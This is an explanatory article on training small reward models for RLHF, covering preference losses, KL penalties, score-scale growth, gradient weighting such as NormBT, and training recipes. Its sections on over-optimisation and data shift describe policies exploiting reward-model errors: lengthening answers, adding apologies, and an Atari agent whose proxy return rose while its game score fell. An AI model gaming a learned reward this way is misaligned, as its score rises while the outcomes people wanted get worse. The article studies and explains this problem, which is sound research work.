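# Training small reward models stably: causes of instability, regularisation, and effects on the trained policy

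## What a reward model is and how a policy is trained on it

A reward model is a neural network that gives an output a single score, which should reflect how much people would prefer that output to the alternatives. The output can be a text or a stretch of behaviour, such as two seconds of a simulated robot walking. Researchers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an approach to training AI systems on tasks that people find hard to specify but fairly easy to judge. First, people compare pairs of outputs, and the network learns scores that agree with their choices. Then a second model, the policy, produces its own outputs and learns to obtain high scores for them. For language models, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts another step before these two, which produces a model that can already follow users' questions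 and serves as the policy's starting point.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it prohibitively expensive for people to score the policy's behaviour at every step. They instead asked people to compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long, trained a reward network on the answers, and used the network to score the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the task's real reward, though each human-feedback result came from a single run. They also noted that training on a learned reward tended to be less stable and more variable, even where average performance was comparable.

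### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records only which of two outputs somebody preferred, so something has to connect that choice to a pair of numbers. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B is A's share of their combined strength. Network outputs can be negative, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score $r$:

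$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The second form follows, as Lambert shows line by line, from dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Its input here, the preferred output's score minus the rejected one's, is the margin. Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

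$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If a reward model gives two answers to the same prompt scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the exponentials of the scores are 4.48 and 1.65. The model therefore assigns a probability of 4.48/6.13, or 0.73, to the first answer being preferred. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person did prefer that answer (with natural logarithms, as throughout), and 1.31 if they preferred the other. A model that scores the two answers equally gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 whichever one the person preferred. This is a useful baseline for reading training curves.

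Now add 10 to both scores, making them 11.5 and 10.5. Both exponentials grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, which cancels, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss still 0.31. The loss depends only on the margin. The added constant is called the offset, and it can differ from prompt to prompt because the two texts in a pair normally answer the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) formally defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent reward functions give identical preference probabilities. A score of 4 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another are therefore no evidence that the first answer is better, because comparisons within prompts don't determine how scores compare across prompts.

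The loss does depend on the scale of the scores, meaning how widely they spread. Doubling 1.5 and 0.5 to 3 and 1 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. On pairs that the network already ranks correctly, scaling up the scores always lowers the loss. The next section covers the consequences.

For a stretch of behaviour the network scores each moment separately. At step $t$ it receives what the agent observed, $o_t$, and the action it took, $a_t$, and outputs a score for that step. Christiano and colleagues add up the scores over each clip and put the sums where the single scores stood before:

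$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If one clip of three steps earns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another earns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the sums are 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability is again 0.73. The label concerns only the totals. Which step deserved the credit is something the network has to work out from many overlapping clips. (The plain sum also assumes that people do not care when in the clip the good part happens, an assumption the paper states openly.)

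Adding a constant to every step's score cancels out of the comparison only if the two clips have the same number of steps. The constant can also affect policy training. If an episode can end early, for example because the robot falls over, a positive constant rewards the policy for staying upright and a negative one rewards it for falling quickly. This problem does not arise when each text gets a single score. Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to zero mean before passing them to the policy, because the comparisons do not determine their offset.

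### Two families of small reward network

Reward networks in control tasks are tiny. Two layers of 64 units each were enough for the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments. If observation and action together come to 20 numbers, such a network has about 5,600 weights, far fewer than a single layer of a modern language model. The weights start at random values, so everything the network learns about the task comes from the comparisons. For Atari games, the input is a stack of four consecutive screen images, which first passes through a few convolutional layers (layers that detect local patterns in an image). These networks also tend to be trained alongside the policy. In the 2017 method, three processes ran in parallel: the policy generated behaviour, people compared clips of it, and the reward network was refitted to all the comparisons so far. The reward used to train the policy therefore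 kept changing.

In the other family, the reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns the hidden state, the vector the model computes for the text so far, into a probability for every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. The new layer is linear and has a single output, the score, which is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. If the hidden state has 1,024 entries, the new layer has 1,024 weights and perhaps a bias. Lambert takes the hidden state at the last real token, usually an end-of-text marker, because in a model that processes text from left to right only that position depends on the whole answer. The construction has changed little since *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which initialised the reward model as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding. *Learning to summarize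 from human feedback* (2020) did the same with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the larger of which is well outside the small range.

So nearly all the weights in this second family are already pretrained on language, and only the new layer starts from scratch. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also tried two smaller models but left them out because they predicted preferences barely better than chance.

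Small reward models are useful mainly because the reward model must score every output the policy samples during training, often while sharing memory with the policy, so a smaller one lets training run faster and with less compute. Labels are also scarce, and a few hundred comparisons suit a model with a few thousand weights better than one with billions.

### Ways of using the scores

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. It draws n outputs from the starting model for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the outputs affects the choice, so the offset and scale of the scores don't matter. Each answer requires n times as much sampling.

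Best-of-n still amounts to a new policy, since its answers have a different distribution from the starting model's. The standard measure of the difference is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over outputs sampled from the new policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The divergence grows slowly with $n$, from 1.8 for 16 samples to 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000, the most they tried.

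Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's weights so that it produces better answers on the first attempt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), raises the probability of actions whose results are better than predicted by a separate network, the critic. It clips its objective so that moving far from the previous policy in one update brings no extra gain. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied to language models, samples several outputs for one prompt and compares each output's score with the average of the others. It raises the probability of outputs that score above that average and lowers the probability of those that score below it, with larger changes for larger differences.

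PPO typically keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the critic and the reward model. RLOO has no critic, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a tutorial, gives the saved memory as its advantage over PPO. RLOO also removes a constant offset in the scores, because it subtracts from each output's score the mean score of the other outputs for the same prompt. Three outputs with scores of 3, 2 and 1 therefore receive +1.5, 0 and −1.5, and so do three outputs with scores of 13, 12 and 11.

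With either algorithm it is common to charge the policy for moving away from its starting model. This is the KL penalty. Writing $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_0$ for the starting model, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the output, the policy trains on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.3 from its score. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the charge comes to $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial, because without it the model's text loses coherence. Practice is less uniform than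 that suggests, though. Gao and colleagues set the coefficient to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs.

For a fixed reward model one can write down the policy that does best under the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the average of $R$ gives $\beta \log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the average is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

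Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their scores are again 1.5 and 0.5. The best policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.73 when $\beta = 1$, 0.88 when $\beta = 0.5$, and 0.99995 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the starting model had instead given the first answer a probability of 0.1, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ would give it only 0.23 despite its higher score, because the starting model's probabilities have a large effect unless $\beta$ is small.

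Adding 10 to both scores changes none of these figures, because $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general statement. Doubling both scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. So a value of $\beta$ that worked with one reward model may be far too weak or too strong with another whose scores have a different spread, even if the two models rank every pair the same way.

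Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly for real text, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning instead tries to approach $\pi^*$ by trial and error, and a run may end far from it.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward

A reward model's score is only a stand-in for what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) states that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the policy's score from that model, but improves the policy in people's judgement only for a while, after which performance often begins to regress. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further training raises the reward model's score while the true reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the true reward must fall. Gao and colleagues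 give answer length as an example of over-optimisation. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained on its scores will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

Finding when this stage begins would require asking people about the policy's outputs repeatedly during training, with enough answers each time to detect small differences. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and defined its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded both scores along the way. The gold score shows whether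 optimising the proxy has actually improved the outputs. Because of offset invariance, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before comparing models.

The gold model is normally much larger than the proxies, to mimic human preferences being too complex for the network that learns them. Aouad and colleagues widened this gap, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, the largest of which is slightly above the small range. They produced up to 300,000 comparisons and scored 8,192 sampled answers for each of 128 test prompts. Besides using best-of-n, they applied the formula for the best policy directly to those samples, reweighting each answer by the exponential of its scaled score. This let them study the effect of the penalty without training a policy.

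In control tasks, the simulator provides a gold reward. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used this reward to generate artificial comparisons for some runs and to evaluate the trained policies in all the benchmark tasks.

Most of the evidence on whether a technique for small reward models helps the policy comes from experiments of this kind. A gold model measures how far the proxy departs from its labels but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot measure how far those labels depart from what people intended, for instance when a labeller picks the answer that merely looks right. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for a gold model to stand in for a human judge. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than the gold score indicates.

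## Why training on preference pairs is unstable

Researchers call reward models unstable for at least four different reasons, and a cure for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Sometimes instability shows in the reward model's training curves, where the scores drift up or down together or spread apart. Sometimes it shows only when someone trains the same network with two different seeds and gets models that have nearly equal test accuracy but score new outputs differently. A finished model may also flip its preferences under harmless rewording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines such a flip as a pair that the model ranks correctly until a change of wording reverses its ranking without changing people's preference. Policy training may also collapse, so that the policy repeats a few high-scoring answers or gets worse at the task while its score rises.

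These problems can occur separately. A reward model whose scores grow without limit may still rank every pair correctly, and best-of-n sampling then picks the same answers as it would with a model whose scores stay bounded. Training a policy against a reward model can also ruin the policy even when the reward model's own training curves were smooth.

### The loss keeps falling as the margin grows

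The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. For a pair that the network misranks by the same amount, the loss is $\log(1+e^{m})$, which equals $m + \log(1+e^{-m})$.

| Size of the margin | Loss on a correctly ranked pair | Loss on a wrongly ranked pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
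| 8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 |

Once a network ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score lowers the training loss without teaching the network anything about which outputs people prefer. It also raises the loss on any held-out pairs that the network ranks wrongly. Suppose the model ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly and all the margins have the same size. As that size goes from 2 to 4 to 8, the average held-out loss goes from 0.73 to 1.22 to 2.40, while accuracy stays at 70%. Giving both outputs in every pair the same score would produce a lower loss, 0.69. The lowest possible loss at this accuracy is 0.61, at a margin of 0.85, where the sigmoid of the margin equals the accuracy of 0.7. At larger margins, the model is more confident than its accuracy warrants, and the held-out loss rises even if the ranking doesn't change.

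In the simplest case the speed of this growth is known exactly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear predictors trained by gradient descent on data that some linear predictor can classify without error. They proved that after $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set. A reward model with frozen hidden states and a trainable last layer is a problem of exactly this kind, since its Bradley-Terry loss is the ordinary logistic loss applied to the difference between two hidden states.

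The margin never stops growing, but it grows only logarithmically because the slope of the loss is about $e^{-m}$ at a large margin $m$. A margin that increases by $e^{-m}$ per step reaches roughly $\log t$ after $t$ steps, so getting from 4 to 8 means training for about 55 times as long.

Soudry and colleagues also proved that the validation loss must eventually grow at least as fast as $\log t$ if $\hat{w}$ misclassifies even one validation example. In their example, which is an image classifier and not a reward model, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass over the training data), while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise using the error rate, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

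Training for as long as accuracy keeps rising is good advice for a classifier, where only the sign of the output matters, but it is incomplete for a reward model. Doubling the scores affects the policy like halving the KL coefficient $\beta$, so training a reward model for longer to improve its accuracy may also weaken the KL penalty without changing $\beta$.

Margins can also grow faster than in the linear case, because in practice the hidden states are trainable too. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters as reward models and found that the length of the last layer's weight vector stayed close to its initial value of 1. In the two 3-billion-parameter models, the average distance between the two hidden states of a pair grew during a single epoch, so the growth in their margins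 came from changes in the hidden states rather than in the last layer.

Labelling each pair several times would limit the margin between the two rewards. If nine people out of ten prefer A to B, the average loss over their ten labels is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, and rises at larger margins. With one label per pair, a network flexible enough to fit every label, including the wrong ones, can keep lowering the loss by increasing the margin.

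Graded labels such as "slightly better" or "significantly better" don't remove the problem, even though they give some information about the size of the margin. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces losses for such labels that learn the thresholds between grades along with the scores. It shows that if some solution places every training pair between the correct thresholds, the set of solutions is unbounded without regularisation. This is because multiplying the scores and the thresholds by the same large number keeps every pair in its interval and drives the loss towards zero.

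### Updates are small when the two hidden states are close

Write the score as $r = w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the last layer's weights and $b$ its bias. For a pair with hidden states $h_+$ (preferred) and $h_-$ (rejected), the bias cancels and the margin is $m = w\cdot(h_+ - h_-)$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the derivative of the margin with respect to $w$ is $h_+ - h_-$. By the chain rule,

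$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\,\sigma(-m)\,(h_+ - h_-), \qquad \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right\| = \sigma(-m)\,\|h_+ - h_-\|$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ measures how wrong the model is. It is 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. The other factor, the distance between the hidden states, does not depend on whether the ranking is right.

If the model misranks two pairs, each with a margin of −1, and the hidden states are 10 apart in the first pair and 0.5 apart in the second, the gradients have sizes of 7.3 and 0.37. A third pair, also 10 apart but correctly ranked with a margin of 2, has a gradient of 1.2, more than three times that of the second pair. The imbalance is even larger in how far each pair's own margin moves. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the margin by $\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\|h_+ - h_-\|^2$, so the first pair's margin moves 400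 times as far as the second's.

The same algebra applies to the networks used in control, where a clip's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. $h_+$ and $h_-$ are then the sums of the hidden states over the two clips, so two clips of a robot moving in nearly the same way will give a weak update whichever one the person chose.

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a defect of the Bradley-Terry loss and propose a correction. Their derivation is exact for the last layer. For the layers below, they assume the network is locally smooth and obtain an upper bound of the same form, the error times the distance times a constant. They also checked the relation empirically, because an upper bound alone does not show that close and distant pairs differ in practice. On gemma-2b-it, a model of about 2 billion parameters, the hidden-state distance correlated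 at 0.93 with the size of the full gradient of the margin. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training.

They then measured gradients on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew steadily with the distance. The benchmark's reasoning category had the closest hidden states and the weakest gradients, because its paired answers can be nearly identical. In one example, two Go programs for finding the largest prime factor of $n$ differ only in that the right one tests whether the candidate factor $j$ is prime, while the wrong one tests $n$. Safety pairs, in which one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, are much further apart.

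The proposed loss, NormBT, gives each pair a weight that is inversely proportional to the distance:

$$L_{\text{NormBT}} = -\,\frac{\mu}{\|h_+ - h_-\| + \epsilon}\,\log\sigma(m)$$

Here $\mu$ is a running mean of the distance, updated after every batch to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. No gradient flows through the weight, so the network cannot lower the loss by pushing hidden states apart to shrink the weight. With $\mu = 5$, the two misranked pairs above get weights of 0.5 and 10, and both last-layer gradients are about 3.7. The weighting adds negligible computation because the network has already computed the hidden states.

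The formula implies that NormBT equalises the size of the updates but not their effect on the margins. The distant pair's margin still moves 20 times as far as the close pair's, instead of 400 times as far without NormBT. NormBT also does not stop the scores from growing, because the weights average about one and the loss on a correctly ranked pair still falls as its margin rises.

Xie and colleagues trained both base models for one epoch on 80,000 pairs from each of two data sets, Unified-Feedback and Skywork-Reward-Preference. They tried different learning rates for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and reported its best result. The figures are the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each model ranked correctly.

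| Base model | Training data | Average, Bradley-Terry | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

The gains are mostly in reasoning, as expected from the theory. Elsewhere they are small or absent, and Llama trained on the Skywork data lost about two points on ordinary chat and one on safety. In a repeat with five seeds per loss on 40,000 pairs, reasoning improved by 5.2 points (±2.1) and the average by 1.5 (±0.6), so the main result is unlikely to be due to a lucky seed.

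The comparisons with other remedies all used Unified-Feedback, and the figures here are for gemma-2b-it unless noted. Label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain, lowered the average from 72.3 to 70.0 and clearly hurt reasoning. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the way it shrinks every update by the same amount, including those that were already tiny. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, label smoothing lowered the average by less than a point, and reasoning accuracy rose slightly. Two losses that use the annotators' ratings to set or weight the margin ended within about a point of plain Bradley-Terry, as did a penalty that keeps the scores near zero. Clipping the overall gradient is probably the first remedy to try, because it is a one-line change and raised reasoning accuracy to 78.0, a gain about half as large as NormBT's.

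NormBT is also sensitive to how its weight is computed. Without the running mean, average accuracy fell to 67.8 and reasoning to 65.0, far below plain Bradley-Terry, the loss it was meant to improve. The paper attributes this to distances shifting a lot during training, which makes a weight based on the raw distance shift too. A raw weight of one over the distance also changes the overall step size, so some of the drop may come from a learning rate that no longer suited the loss. Measuring closeness by the angle between the hidden states, or by averaging the states over the whole text, also did worse than plain Bradley-Terry.

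Xie and colleagues tested the effect on the policy only through best-of-n sampling. For 1,000 held-out prompts, they sampled up to 402 answers each, used the reward models to select among them, and scored the selected answers with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. NormBT's selections had higher gold scores than those of every baseline, and adding its weights to each rival loss improved that loss's results too. But the gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback data, the same source as the small models' training pairs, so it may make some of the same mistakes. Best-of-n also ignores the scale of the scores. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a policy by reinforcement learning on these models. On Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark they describe as better correlated with results after RLHF, NormBT's advantage was only half a point (51.3 against 50.8).

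A more basic objection is that weak updates on close pairs are sometimes desirable. Two answers may have similar hidden states because they are near-duplicates, in which case the label is close to random, but NormBT still gives the pair extra weight. Xie and colleagues recognise this risk and argue that their data contained few such pairs, partly because they had removed pairs with identical ratings. That assumption would be much harder to defend for a few hundred hasty comparisons of robot clips.

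### Few labels leave many reward functions open

Each comparison constrains only one number, the reward margin between the two responses, so a small data set leaves most of what a network could learn unconstrained.

Suppose we freeze a language model whose hidden state has 1,024 entries and train only the last layer on 700 comparisons. If the 700 difference vectors $h_+ - h_-$ are linearly independent, we can choose weights that give each pair any margin. The layer can then fit all 700 labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. Under the same condition, the scores grow without limit.

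The 700 vectors leave 324 dimensions uncovered. Adding any vector from those dimensions to $w$ changes the scores of new outputs but no training margin. Every last-layer gradient update is a multiple of some $h_+ - h_-$, so the component of the random initial weights in those 324 dimensions stays the same throughout training unless something like weight decay removes it. With the usual initialisation, this component accounts for about a third of the initial vector's squared length. It differs between seeds, so two runs will score a new pair differently if its two outputs differ along those directions. By the result of Soudry and colleagues, the trained part of the weights eventually becomes much larger than this component, but it grows only as $\log t$.

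When the whole network is trainable, the algebra is no longer this simple, and more functions fit the data. The reward network that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots in 2017 had about 5,600 weights by the earlier estimate, or eight for each comparison in a set of 700.

This is an example of underspecification, in which the training data and the usual held-out test cannot distinguish between models that behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) demonstrated it on a language model of 340 million parameters by fine-tuning each of five pretrained versions with 20 seeds. Stress tests for shortcuts based on stereotypes gave evidence that underspecification arose in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found the same problem in reward models.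 Models that differed only in their seeds had nearly equal test accuracy but diverged on outputs unlike the training data.

A larger data set may not solve the problem if it covers some kinds of output much better than others. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) offers the intuition that training for several epochs greatly changes the scores of outputs that appear often in the comparisons but hardly changes the scores of those that appear rarely. Rare outputs therefore keep scores close to their initial values, which are random if the model's last layer is new. Some of these scores may be high by chance, and a policy trained to maximise the scores will learn to produce those outputs.

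### The policy changes the data

A reward model learns from an earlier model's outputs. The policy then moves away from those outputs and towards ones that score highly, whether or not the scores are right.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A hypothetical example shows why a held-out test might miss such an error. Suppose one in a hundred of the starting model's answers contains an apology, and the reward model wrongly adds 2 to its score. Only about two test pairs in a hundred include an apology, so the error barely lowers accuracy. But under the formula for the best policy, the odds of an apology rise by a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ if the answers otherwise score the same. At $\beta = 1$, the share of answers with an apology rises from 1% to 7%. At $\beta = 0.1$,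 practically every answer contains one. If longer training had doubled the reward model's scores, the share at $\beta = 1$ would be 36%, so growth in the scale of the scores makes this kind of error more damaging.

In control tasks, a policy can reach states that the reward model's training data doesn't cover. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) stresses that a reward model should be accurate even in states the agent has never visited, which ordinary training doesn't provide. In one experiment, a new agent trained from scratch on a frozen copy of a fully trained reward model for an Atari game, taken from the best seed. The agent's return under the reward model rose while its game score fell sharply. The reward model had been refitted as the original agent's behaviour changed, but the new agent explored from the beginning against a fixed reward model and found errors that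 no new comparisons would correct.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested whether collecting new comparisons from the current policy reduces over-optimisation. The experiments were simulations with a gold reward model, and alternated between refitting the reward model and retraining the policy. Over-optimisation decreased with each iteration, but the improvement began to level off after three iterations, and some over-optimisation always remained.

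Refitting the reward model can also destabilise training. A refitted network may return the same ranking with all its scores higher or more widely spread. The policy's reward then changes even though nobody's preferences have, and a critic trained to predict the old scores becomes inaccurate. Normalising the scores after each refit, as Christiano and colleagues did, is therefore important for stability.

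*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports another kind of shift, in which the policy's hidden states for the same answer differ significantly between training steps. This matters for reward models that take those hidden states as input, such as the one the paper proposes. It matters little for most small reward models, because they are separate, frozen networks that give a fixed text the same score throughout policy training.

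### Which causes are worse in small networks

Scale growth should be at least as bad in large networks as in small ones, because the theorem requires only that the network can separate its training pairs, and a larger network can separate more of them. This is an inference, since Hong and colleagues show the growth in only two models, both with 3 billion parameters, which cannot reveal a trend with size. A network of a few thousand weights trained on tens of thousands of conflicting comparisons may be unable to fit them all, in which case its best margins are finite. The same network loses this protection if it is trained on only a few hundred comparisons.

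The last-layer gradient has the same form at every model size, but a smaller language model may well give nearly identical hidden states to a correct program and a subtly broken one more often than a larger model would. If so, its training would be less stable. This is untested, because Xie and colleagues used two models of similar size from different families, which cannot isolate the effect of size.

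With few labels, a network's pretraining probably matters more than its number of weights. A control network starts from random weights, so only the comparisons and the architecture constrain what it learns. A pretrained language model of 200 million parameters already represents much of what distinguishes a good summary from a bad one. The tiny control networks therefore probably depend more on their seed, although no experiment has compared the two families directly. Eisenstein and colleagues tested language models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Even at the largest size, there was still a gap between the scores a reward model gave its top-rated outputs and the scores those outputs got from models that differed only in seed.

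Shifting data affect any reward model that guides a policy. A small one is probably at a disadvantage when the policy is much larger, because the policy can produce variations that the reward network represents poorly, but this too is an inference. In control tasks, the target moves because the reward network is refitted during policy training, so a large network refitted on the same schedule would have the same problem.

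Rewording can flip the preferences of large reward models as well as small ones. *reWordBench* (2025) gives an example of a 27-billion-parameter model, among the best on RewardBench at the time, that reversed its preference when only a few words of the input changed.

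## Choosing the network and the optimiser settings

Published recipes for small reward networks use learning rates (which scale the size of each update) that differ by a factor of 100, and the number of passes over the comparisons ranges from one to a hundred or more. Much of this variation comes from how the network is initialised, because random weights must change much more during training than those of a pretrained language model.

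Two papers on control tasks report both their reward-model training settings and results for the trained policies. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to fly a simulated jet, mainly to test decision trees as reward functions, with an ordinary network for comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained reward networks on comparisons and five other kinds of artificial feedback, for ten tasks including walking robots and highway driving.

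For language, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarisation experiments with open models. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) trained much smaller reward models but did not train a policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose reward model, at 6 billion parameters, is outside the small range but is included here for comparison.

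| Recipe | Network | Optimiser and learning rate | Batch | Passes over the data | Learning rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bewley and colleagues | 3 layers of 256 units | Adam, $3\times10^{-4}$ | 32 pairs | 100 batches after each of 200 episodes | 6 |
| Metz and colleagues | 6 layers of 256 units | Adam, $1\times10^{-5}$, weight decay $10^{-2}$ | 128 | Up to 100, with early stopping (patience 5) | Up to 0.08 |
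| Pan | Encoders, 150 and 400 million parameters | AdamW, $1.5\times10^{-5}$ to $9.4\times10^{-5}$, weight decay $10^{-5}$ | 256 pairs | 1 | 0.002 to 0.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Language models, 1 and 2.8 billion (also 6.9 billion) | AdamW, $3\times10^{-6}$ | 64 pairs | 1 | 0.0044 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Language model, 6 billion | $9\times10^{-6}$ | 64 prompts | 1 | 0.0046 |

Adam rescales each weight's gradient so that one update usually moves the weight by at most the learning rate. (AdamW is a variant that handles weight decay separately.) The last column is therefore a rough ceiling on how far any weight can move during training. It doesn't include the gradual lowering of the learning rate that several recipes use, and the figure for Metz and colleagues assumes 10,000 training examples.

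### Size and starting weights

Bewley and colleagues trained a network with 30 input features, three hidden layers and about 140,000 weights on at most 1,000 comparisons. The resulting agents were still about as good as agents with direct access to the real reward. On a scale where 0 means equal to those agents and 1 means no better than random, the median results over ten repeats were 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01 on the three tasks. Using a quarter of the comparisons caused no major drop in performance.

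A large surplus of weights therefore does not by itself make a reward model fail. But these runs had favourable conditions, with error-free labels and hand-made input features that included everything the real reward depended on. Bewley and colleagues also cite evidence that extra capacity raises the risk of causal confusion, where a reward model learns to reward something that merely accompanies good behaviour.

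Their decision trees are at the other extreme, since a tree of about 20 leaves can give only about 20 different rewards. The better kind of tree scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 on the same scale. On two of the three tasks, these trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the network did, but the agents trained on them were worse, so choosing a model size by accuracy alone would have led to the wrong choice. One likely reason is that a tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf, so small improvements in flying do not raise it.

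If the network is too small, the loss levels off at a high value on both training and validation pairs. If it is too large for its data, the training loss approaches zero while validation accuracy stalls or falls. Good training curves do not guarantee a good policy. Nearly all the reward networks that Metz and colleagues trained on error-free feedback reached a low validation loss, but on two of the simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged walker, the resulting policies performed much worse than policies trained on the real reward.

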